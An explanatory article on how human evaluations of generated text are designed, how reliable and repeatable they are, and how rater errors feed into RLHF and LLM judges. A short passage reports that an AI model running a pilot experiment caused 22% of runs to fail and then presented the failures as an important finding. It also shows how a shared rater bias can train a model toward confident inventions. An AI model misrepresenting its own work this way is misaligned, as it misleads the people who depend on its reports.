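# Human evaluation of machine-generated text: how reliable and repeatable it is, and what language models trained on human feedback change

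## What is a human evaluation of generated text, and what would make it reliable?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the use of computers to produce text such as summaries, translations, stories and chatbot answers. A human evaluation is a study in which people, called raters, judge such text. Raters may score a text, compare it with another, label its faults or use it to complete a task. Researchers run human evaluations to find out which of two systems writes better, whether a new version improves on an old one, and whether they can trust a cheaper automatic measure.

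Most automatic measures are formulas that compare a generated text with one a person wrote, for instance by counting the words they share. They are quick and cheap, but a summary can share many words with a good one and still get the facts wrong. NLG researchers therefore generally treat human evaluation as the gold standard because, as *Evaluating NLG systems* (van Miltenburg, 2023) explains, human readers ultimately have to appreciate the output. But if raters prefer one system and a different group would have preferred the other, we can't rely on that result or on any automatic measure that researchers checked against the first group's ratings.

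### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a newspaper has to choose between two summarisation systems, A and B, which both shorten articles to three sentences.

The newspaper first has to replace "better" with a quality criterion, meaning the property that raters judge. This could be fluency, informativeness (whether the summary includes the important points) or faithfulness (whether the article supports what the summary states). Even a familiar criterion needs a definition, because people use the same word for different properties. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a review of 165 NLG papers in which "fluency" referred to 15 different criteria. The newspaper is mostly afraid of printing falsehoods, so it picks faithfulness and writes down what counts as unfaithful.

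The items are the texts or sets of texts that raters will judge. The newspaper can't pay people to read its whole archive, so it draws 100 articles at random and has both systems summarise every one. Both systems get the same articles because some are harder to summarise than others, and a system given easier ones would look better than it is. The way of sampling also limits the conclusion. For *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) drew 100 articles from each of two news collections and left out cases with exactly matching summaries. That is sensible for telling systems apart, though it probably makes them look more different than they are across all articles.

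Then the newspaper needs raters. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives a thorough recent example of how to choose them. The study compared human-written summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers recruited candidates on Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and required at least an undergraduate education and a strong command of the language. Every candidate scored 20 test items that a specialist with a doctorate had already scored. The researchers accepted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores correlated with the specialist's at 0.65 or more on every criterion. A filter like this removes careless people, but also careful people who read summaries differently from the specialist.

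The instructions define the criterion and the points on the scale for raters. In *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), 1 means "very poor", 3 "barely acceptable" and 5 "very good", and raters see the labels A, B and C in place of the systems' names. Many researchers also include attention checks. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), one item in ten was a check with an obvious answer, such as an accurate summary next to one with clear fabrications.

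The simplest way to collect judgments is direct rating, in which a rater reads an article and one summary and scores the summary, say from 1 to 5. With 100 articles, two systems and three ratings per summary, the newspaper needs 600 scores and must decide who gives which. If the same three people rated everything, their personal tastes would affect every score. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had five summaries of each of 100 articles. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and gave each block to three raters. No rater did more than one block, so 60 people produced 1,500 judgments for each task.

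Finally, the newspaper averages the ratings for each summary, then averages those results across each system's 100 summaries. Say A scores 4.1 and B scores 3.9. A significance test estimates how often a gap of 0.2 or more would occur by chance if the systems were equally faithful. If that is rare, the newspaper can report the finding that A is more faithful than B, for similar articles and as judged by similar raters. A second study could repeat this finding with different scores, such as 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B.

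### Other ways to put the question

Rating scales are the usual choice. Steen and Markert counted 95 human evaluations in papers on new summarisers from 2017 to 2019, and 43 of them used such scales. Nothing fixes what a 4 means, so one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and people are not consistent with themselves either. Tang and colleagues asked 43 raters, without advance warning, to redo 860 annotations a week later, and ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92. That is far more than the 0.2 gap between A and B. The gap can still be meaningful, since individual changes partly cancel out over 300 ratings per system, but a single score is weak evidence of a text's quality.

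In a relative rating, the rater sees both summaries of an article and chooses the more faithful one instead of scoring each on a scale. If A wins on 58 of the 100 articles, its win rate is 0.58. Longer rankings can also be converted to win rates. Liu and colleagues had raters rank six summaries at a time, then counted how often one ranked above the other for each pair. Human-written summaries beat the individual models at rates between 0.66 and 0.90. A win rate doesn't measure how good the summaries are, because A can beat B when both are good or when both are full of errors.

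Best-worst scaling reduces the number of judgments needed to compare larger sets of texts. The rater sees several summaries, typically four, and names only the best and the worst. The newspaper would have to add two summaries to its own pair, perhaps one by an editor and one that copies the article's first three sentences. The rater's two answers then settle five of the six pairings, all except the one between the two middle summaries. A text's score, as given in *You are an expert annotator* (2024), is the number of times it was best minus the number of times it was worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. If A's summary is best on 40 of 100 articles and worst on 15, A scores (40 − 15)/100 = 0.25. If B's is best on 25 and worst on 20, B scores 0.05.

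Whether choosing is more reliable than scoring seems to depend on the texts being judged. One test is split-half reliability, which divides the judgments into two independent groups, computes the systems' scores in each, and correlates the two sets of scores. For factual consistency on the CNN/DailyMail news collection, Tang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.88 with best-worst scaling and 0.46 with five-point ratings. On XSum, another news collection, ratings did slightly better, with 0.93 against 0.90. Each correlation rests on just four systems, so the exact values deserve little trust. Tang and colleagues note that many of the CNN/DailyMail summaries had received a 4 or a 5, and suggest that a forced choice helped distinguish summaries so close in quality.

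Steen and Markert, using CNN/DailyMail articles, also found that ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence, but rating was more reliable for repetition. Most of the summaries had no repetition, yet raters still had to rank them. Perhaps a forced choice helps when differences are small but real and adds noise when there are none, though neither study tested this directly.

In error marking, raters identify specific problems in a text rather than give only a verdict. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), they select the smallest stretch of text that contains a problem, choose an error type, rate its severity and explain their reason. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) classifies factual errors in each sentence into seven types. If an article reports that the US regulator approved an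 Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it has the wrong relation, and a summary saying it approved a COVID-19 vaccine has the wrong entity. The newspaper would learn how many of each system's summaries contain an error, say 20 of A's and 31 of B's, and what kinds of errors they contain. It could still ask for an overall choice afterwards, as in *FRSUM* (2022), where raters marked the errors in two systems' summaries and then judged which was more informative.

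Marking errors in text is hard, and people often mark different things. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short machine-written hotel descriptions, after three pilot studies and with a bonus for attentive work. Only 24% passed the attention checks. In-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The study compared two groups of raters using F1, which is 1 when both mark exactly the same passages and 0 when they share none. For longer source texts, F1 was 0.34, or 0.20 if the error type also had to match. The problem is milder in translation, where the overlap between human annotators' marks reached 0.51 at best in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

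In a task-based evaluation, researchers give people the text, set them a task and measure how well and how fast they do it, rather than asking for their opinion. Van Miltenburg classifies this as extrinsic evaluation, which looks at a system's effect on something outside the text, while intrinsic evaluation looks at the text by itself. The newspaper could have readers answer factual questions using A's or B's summary. Each reader should get only one summary of a given article, because someone who has read A's summary already knows some of the answers.

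In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) ran such a study with graduate students, who answered questions, assigned topic labels and judged how similar two articles were. When they read summaries instead of full articles, the students needed about 60% less time for the first two tasks and 42% less for the third. They labelled topics just as well, but when the questions came from the full article, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 0.51 to 0.24. Summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, ranked second among the systems for topic labelling but second to last for question answering, apparently because they were general and left out details. A newspaper that wants to know which system is more useful therefore has to decide what its readers use summaries for.

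### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters in one study give the same judgment, usually corrected for chance. For example, if two raters each label 100 summaries "good" or "bad", their agreement before that correction is the percentage of summaries that both gave the same label.

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 80 | 8 | 88 |
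| Rater 1: bad | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 summaries, so observed agreement is 0.85. But both say "good" most of the time, and two people who do that will often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, estimates this from each rater's own habits. If the labels were independent, both would say "good" with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 and both "bad" with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.78. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

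κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

(The 0.31 comes from the unrounded figures.) A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally consider values above 0.6 acceptable, so these two raters' agreement is too low. But if they had disagreed on the same 15 items and split the rest evenly, with both choosing "good" for 43 and "bad" for 42, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70.

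The effect can be extreme. In one part of the annotation for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a rater chose the dominant label every time and kappa came out at 0.000. It has to: when one rater never varies, observed and chance agreement are the same number. Pagnoni and colleagues had three raters decide whether sentences were factual. On average 91% of raters sided with the majority, and the version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.58. (The 91% flatters a little, because with three raters and two labels it can never fall below 67%.)

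The low kappa in the table reflects real disagreement about which summaries are bad. Of the 20 summaries that at least one rater called "bad", the raters agreed on only 5, which is poor agreement for a newspaper that wants to catch the bad ones. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that copes better with lopsided labels, gives about 0.81 on the same table because it puts chance agreement at only 0.22. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, chance agreement is never observed. It follows from an assumption about how people would label if they had nothing in common, so switching coefficients changes the question being answered.

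Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to observed and expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing judgments, and with scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. James (2026) reviews these and other coefficients in *Counting on Consensus* and notes that no coefficient in the kappa family has universally accepted thresholds. An agreement figure also depends on which raters it includes. Liu and colleagues report an alpha of at least 0.70 on every criterion, but they computed it after dropping raters whose scores differed too much from everyone else's.

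### Reliability, validity, repeatability, reproducibility

A human evaluation is reliable if the same texts get similar scores from another rater, or from the same rater at a later time. Reliability can differ between scores for individual texts and average scores for systems. For coherence ratings, Steen and Markert found an alpha of only 0.22 on individual summaries, while the systems' average scores in two independent halves of the data correlated at 0.96. Even high agreement within one study does not show that a second study would reach the same result.

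Validity is whether the scores measure what the researchers meant to measure. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, list it as construct validity among the field's recurring worries. Raters who score a summary's faithfulness without opening the article might agree closely with each other, but their scores would measure how trustworthy the summary sounds. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters of the hotel descriptions marked information as an error when they could not find it quickly in a long source text. If so, the marks partly measured how hard the information was to find.

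The other two notions concern running the study again. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) defines an experiment as repeatable if others can run it again with an identical design. Its results are reproducible if they come out the same, or support the same findings, when the experiment is run again. Repeatability depends mostly on records of the texts, the raters, the number of judgments for each, and exactly what was on the screen. Even small gaps in these records can make a study hard to repeat. For example, the appendix of *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework*, the source of the "barely acceptable" scale, describes four criteria, while the instructions to raters refer to five. Even a perfectly documented study can produce different results when it is repeated.

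Other authors define the last two terms differently, and some of their definitions contradict each other. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) lists several. The Association for Computing Machinery says that a different team reproduces a result if it uses some of the original authors' materials, and replicates it if it uses none. Chris Drummond argued that rerunning an experiment exactly is only replication, and that reproduction means reaching the same result by other means.

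Belz proposed borrowing definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, where repeatability is how close repeated measurements are under the same conditions and reproducibility is how close they are under changed conditions. For example, seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum gave between 87.2 and 92 grams, and most of the difference comes from a cleaning in 1991. Repeatability in this sense is a number computed from scores, for instance with CV*, a measure of spread corrected for small samples, while in the 2023 sense it means whether anyone could run the experiment at all.

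### Human judgments in training, and models as judges

Relative ratings have a second use, which is to train the systems themselves. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) notes that choosing the better of two summaries is also the format behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for summarisation. RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same request. Developers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer *a* a number *r(a)*, so that

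P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r(a)* − *r(b)*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 0.5. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 0.88. Training adjusts *r* to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. A reward, like a win rate, therefore doesn't measure absolute quality.

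The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People no longer need to read each answer at this stage, because the reward model predicts which answers they would prefer.

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare texts in place of a person. The prompt can look much like the instructions a human rater gets. For example, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the model receives an article and two summaries, must pick A or B, and rates the strength of its preference from 1 to 3.

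## Why do human judgments matter more now that language models write so well?

For a long time, researchers mostly compared machine-written texts using automatic formulas. The best known are BLEU (2002), designed for translation, and ROUGE (2004), designed for summaries. Both compare a text's wording with a reference, usually one that a person wrote for the same input. This was tolerable while machine-written text was mostly worse than the reference. Language models can now write text that is better than the reference but gets a lower score because its wording differs.

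### How the formulas count shared words

Suppose an article reports that a council turned down a new bridge, and the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan for a new bridge." System A writes "Councillors voted against building another bridge," which is correct. System B writes "The council approved the plan for a new bridge," which is the opposite of what happened.

ROUGE counts what a summary shares with the reference. In the simplest version, ROUGE-1, the usual score is

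ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

B shares eight words with the reference, and both are nine words long, so B's ROUGE-1 score is 16/18 = 0.89. A shares only "bridge" and scores 2/15 = 0.13. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, which gives B 0.75 and A zero. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. Here it gives the same scores as ROUGE-1.

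BLEU puts more weight on phrases. It calculates the fractions of the system's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, then multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. For B the fractions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which gives 0.66. A gets zero because it shares no pair of words with the reference. Texts shorter than the reference also lose points, since otherwise a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so one sentence like A doesn't make the total zero.

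More references would help. If someone had also written "Councillors voted against another bridge", A would have scored much higher. But nobody can write out every good three-sentence summary of a long article, let alone every good answer to an open question. Because an exact copy of the reference gets the top score, a text that improves on the reference must score lower.

Researchers knew about these faults long before chatbots. Dhar and colleagues reviewed methodological papers from 1981 to 2024, including complaints from the 2000s that measuring shared wording misses differences in meaning and that automatic scores match human judgments poorly. People kept using the scores partly because large differences still seemed trustworthy. Earlier studies had found that differences of about five ROUGE points (out of 100) or more tended to agree with human preferences.

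### GPT-3 wins with readers and loses on ROUGE

That rule of thumb failed in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), which compared summaries from three systems. GPT-3 was given only an article and an instruction to summarise it in a set number of sentences. BRIO, a specialised summariser trained on large collections of articles with reference summaries, had some of the best published scores at the time. T0 was a general model whose training had included some of the same collections.

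The researchers gathered 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, published between March and June 2022 so that GPT-3 was unlikely to have been trained on them. For each news source they hired 60 people, who read five articles each, so every article had three raters. The raters saw all three summaries, picked the best and the worst (ties were allowed) and wrote down their reasons. The researchers asked them to judge by what they would like to see when browsing the web, and gave them no definition of quality.

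The table gives the percentage of articles on which a majority of raters named each system best or worst. It also gives each system's ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, on the standard test collections for CNN and BBC news.

| | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
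| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

Readers ranked GPT-3 first for both sources, but it scored lowest on ROUGE-L and BLEU. On the BBC collection, BRIO's ROUGE-L score was twice GPT-3's, yet readers called BRIO's summaries the worst on more than half of the articles. These gaps in metric scores are larger than five points, and they favor the systems readers liked less.

The references explain much of this. In XSum, the BBC collection, each reference summary is the article's original first sentence, which was removed from the text. BRIO had learned to imitate such sentences, and when it was given complete articles, about 30% of its summaries were obviously broken. Goyal and colleagues replaced those with better attempts where they could, but BRIO still came last. T0 beat GPT-3 on the three test collections it had been trained on and fell slightly behind on the fourth, which was new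 to it. The scores therefore partly measured how well a system knew the style of the references.

The experiment has weaknesses. The ROUGE scores come from older articles than the ones the raters read, though GPT-3 may have seen some of the older articles in training, which should have helped it. GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries were also longer than BRIO's (about 28 words against 20), which may have won it some votes. The raters also did not agree closely. All three chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one rater put the runner-up first on more than 60%. Overall, the raters still clearly preferred GPT-3.

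Goyal and colleagues also tried measures that compare a summary with its article instead of with a reference summary, but none of them reproduced the readers' ranking for both news sources. Several measures of factual accuracy gave GPT-3's summaries low scores, although the researchers rarely found an error when they read them. Some of these measures were trained on the old reference summaries, so they still gave higher scores to that style.

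### Equal on the index, 17 points apart by hand

Comparisons of current models rely largely on benchmarks, sets of tasks that a program can usually grade. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. Epoch also graded the two models by hand on work that its own staff do, and the gap between them was much larger. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but neither met the standard for employees.

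An earlier round, in October, shows what the percentages mean. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each got 11 tasks, from designing graphics to writing short research reports. They had about the same background information as a new employee, and attempted each task once, without help. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, and Epoch would apply the same requirements to a person's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%.

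*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader has to know what the experiment was for to notice this mistake, and it is hard to write a program that would catch it.

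With so few tasks and one attempt at each, luck could account for part of the 17-point gap, and much of the work wasn't prose. But the result suggests that two models can look the same on tasks with checkable answers and differ a lot on tasks that need judgment. At the moment, someone has to read the work to find that difference.

Human graders make errors too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected many changes that pass the benchmark's automatic tests. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the AI for rejections that human-written code would also have received.

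### Three jobs, and one error in each

Researchers and developers now use human judgments to measure systems, supply the preferences for RLHF, and check LLM judges. A rating error has different consequences in each case. In the newspaper's comparison of systems A and B on 100 articles, raters who don't open the articles might choose B's summary for 12 of them because it sounds more confident, although only A's is faithful.

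When human judgments are used only to measure systems, the error changes the result once. If A was more faithful on 55 articles and B on 45, but the raters wrongly favour B on 12 of A's 55, they report 43 against 57 and the newspaper buys the wrong system. The summaries still exist, so somebody can check them again. Careless errors that were as likely to favour A as B would have partly cancelled out, but these 12 all favour B because they have the same cause.

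Many claims about AI and work still come from human evaluations. In the Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and people compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index was released, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. If the judges consistently overrated polished but useless work, that figure would be too high.

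In RLHF, the error becomes something the model learns to produce. Suppose that whenever a confident invention competes with a plain correct answer, raters choose the invention 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to give the invention a reward about 0.405 higher, because sigmoid(0.405) = 0.6. The language model then trains on these rewards. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal solution is

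new odds = original odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

If the original model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. The raters preferred inventions 60 to 40, but the trained model writes them 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and a stronger penalty would weaken the effect. With β at 1, the model would write inventions 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose them. Still, a slight preference that raters share can become a strong tendency in the model. Random errors are less dangerous here because they shrink the reward differences without reversing them.

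Labellers disagreed quite often in the work that made RLHF well known. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, using about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group, who produced none of the data, agreed on about 77%. If chance agreement between two options is 50%, then 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The same figure would result if there were a common preference on every pair and each labeller independently went against it about one time in six. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers whose data it had not been trained on, so it was nearly as good a guide to one labeller's choice as another labeller was.

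More recent figures for other kinds of judgment suggest that disagreement persists. One is the 68% in METR's study, where experts reviewed code that their own projects had accepted. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports another, from readers trained for three weeks to record facts about research papers. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper gives the number of raters, the readers matched the lead researchers' agreed answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Those questions have much firmer answers than "which reply is better?". Neither figure measures agreement in the data behind current chatbots, though, and companies may get better agreement from specialists or clearer instructions.

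When people check an LLM judge, their answers count as correct. Suppose the newspaper tries two judges on its 100 articles and keeps the one that agrees with the raters more often. The first judge reads every article and is always right, but it scores only 88% because the raters were wrong about the other 12. The second judge is misled by a confident tone, as the raters were, so it makes the same 12 mistakes and scores 100%. The newspaper keeps the second judge and uses it to grade thousands of summaries that no person will look at.

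This makes the quality of the answer key important, and researchers often ask experts to provide it. Expert grading is too slow and expensive to use at scale, so RAND, a US research organisation, compared five methods of grading with language models on four collections of work that experts had already graded. Experts can make mistakes too, and a single agreement score doesn't distinguish the model's errors from the expert's.

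### More human evaluations, but a smaller share

Mei and colleagues examined how often researchers collect human judgments, using 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They had three language models vote on whether each candidate paper studied long-form generation and whether it included a human evaluation. Long-form generation here means free text such as summaries, stories and dialogue, but not translations or code.

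At ACL, one of the field's largest conferences, 192 of 289 long-form papers had a human evaluation in 2023, and 351 of 806 had one in 2025. The number nearly doubled while the share fell from 66% to 44%. Adding up the counts for all the conferences gives a similar picture:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,314 | 2,810 | 4,048 |
| Long-form generation | 731 | 871 | 2,018 |
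| With human evaluation | 446 | 573 | 872 |
| Share of long-form papers | 61% | 66% | 43% |
| Share of all papers | 19% | 20% | 22% |

Mei and colleagues checked some of the models' votes by reading the papers. Of 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for having no human evaluation, three did have one. Of 356 papers that the models had accepted, 72 did not belong. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but missed evaluations can't explain the drop. If 6% of the rejected papers in each year had a human evaluation, the share would still fall from about 63% in 2023 to about 47% in 2025.

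A change in what the field studies may explain more of the fall in the share of long-form papers with a human evaluation. The share of all papers with one hardly moved, while the number of long-form papers almost tripled. Many of the added papers may be ones that would once have studied something else and now happen to have a language model write free text. For example, research on tricking models into unsafe answers is among the most common topics in the sample that Mei and colleagues read in full, and researchers testing such a trick may only want to know whether it worked. The share could therefore have fallen even if people who study summaries or stories kept asking readers to judge them.

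Some researchers probably replaced people with LLM judges. Half of the papers read in full used such a judge, and a fifth of those used it for at least one quality that no person had rated. Mei and colleagues also see researchers increasingly using human evaluation to check the judges, but their figures only partly support this. The share of papers in which people and a language model judged the same quality rose from 4% at EMNLP 2023, another large conference, to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

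Human evaluation may be growing in importance because more depends on each set of judgments, even though the share of studies that use it is not growing. The number of long-form papers without a human evaluation rose from 285 in 2023 to 1,146 in 2025. Where those papers relied on an LLM judge, their results depend on the human ratings used to check that judge, if anyone checked it. Conference papers also leave out most of the comparisons that companies collect for RLHF, and the preferences of the people who made those comparisons influence every conversation with a chatbot trained on them.

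## Can a published human evaluation be run again?

The most direct way to check a set of human judgments is to run the evaluation again. ReproHum, a research project led by Anya Belz and Ehud Reiter with more than 20 partner laboratories, set out to do this for published experiments in natural language processing (NLP), the wider field that includes NLG, to learn what makes results stable. The team planned to have two laboratories repeat each experiment, at first changing only the raters. If the results were close enough, later rounds would also vary the number of raters or the difficulty of the task. The team had to give up this plan because it found too few experiments that anyone could repeat.

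### From 177 papers to 20 experiments

For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched papers published between 2018 and mid-2022 at the ACL conference and in TACL, a leading journal, and found 177 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". After reading them, the team excluded 61, mostly because those papers reported no new human evaluation of a system's output. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, a companion paper by Belz and colleagues, reports that six of the 61 would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to raters. Another nine needed specialists such as doctors or followed people over a long period.

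The team then emailed an author of each remaining paper to ask for the texts that raters saw, the form they filled in, the number and kind of raters, and the total cost. Authors who didn't answer got up to two more emails, the last one from a professor.

| Stage | Papers | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 | |
| Suitable for repetition | 116 | |
| Author replied | 45 | |
| Enough information to proceed | 20 | 28 |
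| Every recorded property clear | 15 | 20 |
| Chosen for repetition | | 6 |

For 71 papers, no author replied. Of the 45 authors who did reply, 16 could not send the texts or the form, and eight stopped answering partway through. The most common explanation was that the author had left the position, usually that of a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Researchers could prevent this loss by depositing the files when they publish, but that wouldn't help the authors at companies who could not share theirs for business reasons.

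The team had to ask the 20 authors who helped for more information about all but two of the 28 experiments, usually over several rounds of emails. Some papers had described their raters as experts, and the authors explained that these were graduate students or colleagues. For eight experiments, the team never learned some of the details, which sometimes included the number of raters or even which texts they had judged.

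### Why the published figures range from 5% to 20%

Only about 5% of the papers gave enough public information for someone to run the evaluation again. With the authors' help, this rises to 15 of 116 papers (13%) if we count only those for which the team could establish every property on its list, or 20 of 115 (17%) if we include five papers with gaps. The team dropped one paper at this stage because its experiment was too different from the others. The companion paper's abstract gives the figure as "about 20%", which seems to be the 17% rounded up.

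The 13% figure is slightly high as an estimate for all human evaluations, because the team had already removed 15 papers as too expensive, specialised or long. Including them in the total lowers the share from 15 of 116 to 15 of 131, or 11%. Attempting to repeat an evaluation requires at least a clear description, and the attempt can still fail even with one.

To check the 5% figure, Belz and colleagues drew 20 papers at random from a larger set of 631, which also included papers from EMNLP. They looked for the texts and the form in the papers, their supplements and any linked files, and found both for one paper. For three others, they found only one of the two. Of the 26 experiments in these papers, the number of raters was clear for 14 and the instructions were clear for three. One paper in 20 matches the earlier 5%, but with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from almost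 zero to about 25%.

The random sample still has the limits of the search, because the larger set was found with the same search phrases. Researchers who call their raters "annotators" or "judges" may report their work better or worse than those who write "participants". Over 90% of the 116 papers were also about systems working in English. Some authors who never answered may still have had the files, so the 13% and 17% measure what an outside researcher who kept asking could obtain in 2022.

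The problem seems to have continued. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers from 2018 to 2025, concludes that the field still lacks consistent standards for documenting raters and their work, and Mei and colleagues also find that important details go unreported. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 149 researchers. Of the 36 who had tried to repeat a human evaluation, their own or someone else's, 26 had trouble getting full details of the design, and 22 found some of the original conditions impossible to recreate. Yet 57% of all respondents agreed that others could easily reproduce their work. Many researchers may overestimate how easy their work is to repeat, although the question covered all kinds of research, not just human evaluation, and people who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to take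 part.

### Six experiments and a change of plan

The team wanted to compare experiments that differed in the number of raters, the difficulty of the task, and the amount of training or expertise. The 20 usable experiments covered too few of the 18 possible combinations, so the team settled for six experiments that balanced the number of raters against each of the other two properties.

While preparing the repetitions, the researchers found flaws in five of the six experiments, and a partner laboratory then found a flaw in the last one, as Reiter reported in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*. Six is a small sample. Even if only about 60% of all such experiments had flaws, six random ones would all be flawed about one time in 20. These six also weren't random, because they came from authors who had kept their files and answered questions. Reiter suspects that such authors care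 more about their research than the ones who didn't reply. If so, flaws could be just as common in other experiments, but nobody can check the ones whose files are missing.

Repeating these flawed experiments exactly would repeat their flaws, but correcting the flaws would make them different experiments, and a new result might come from the correction. Belz and colleagues considered starting with three or four times as many papers, but the emails had already taken an enormous amount of work. They also considered designing new experiments, but these might not have resembled the ones researchers normally run.

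Instead they decided to choose a somewhat larger set of published studies, correct and standardise each one, and have two laboratories run the new version. They would then measure reproducibility by comparing the two new studies with each other. Suppose the newspaper's comparison of summarisers A and B had contained a bug. If two laboratories ran a corrected version and both found A more faithful, that would be good evidence that the corrected method gives stable results, but not that the original ratings were sound.

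In the first batch of repetitions, the team still tried to copy the originals exactly by settling every unclear detail. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that the team had abandoned this as "ultimately infeasible" by the next batch, reasoning that a good evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences. When a detail was missing, the laboratories proposed a solution, and both used it once the project team had approved it.

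I think that standard is sensible because a newspaper can't do much with a finding that depends on a forgotten detail of the form.

However, if the two laboratories' shared solution differs from what the original researchers did, that alone may cause their results to agree with each other and disagree with the original.

The second batch offered experiments from 21 papers. To save money, each laboratory reassessed one quality criterion on one collection of texts. Laboratories could not discuss their work with each other or with the original authors. The project's funding ended in May 2024, and in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) expected that year's round of repetitions to be the last.

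### How a flaw can change the result

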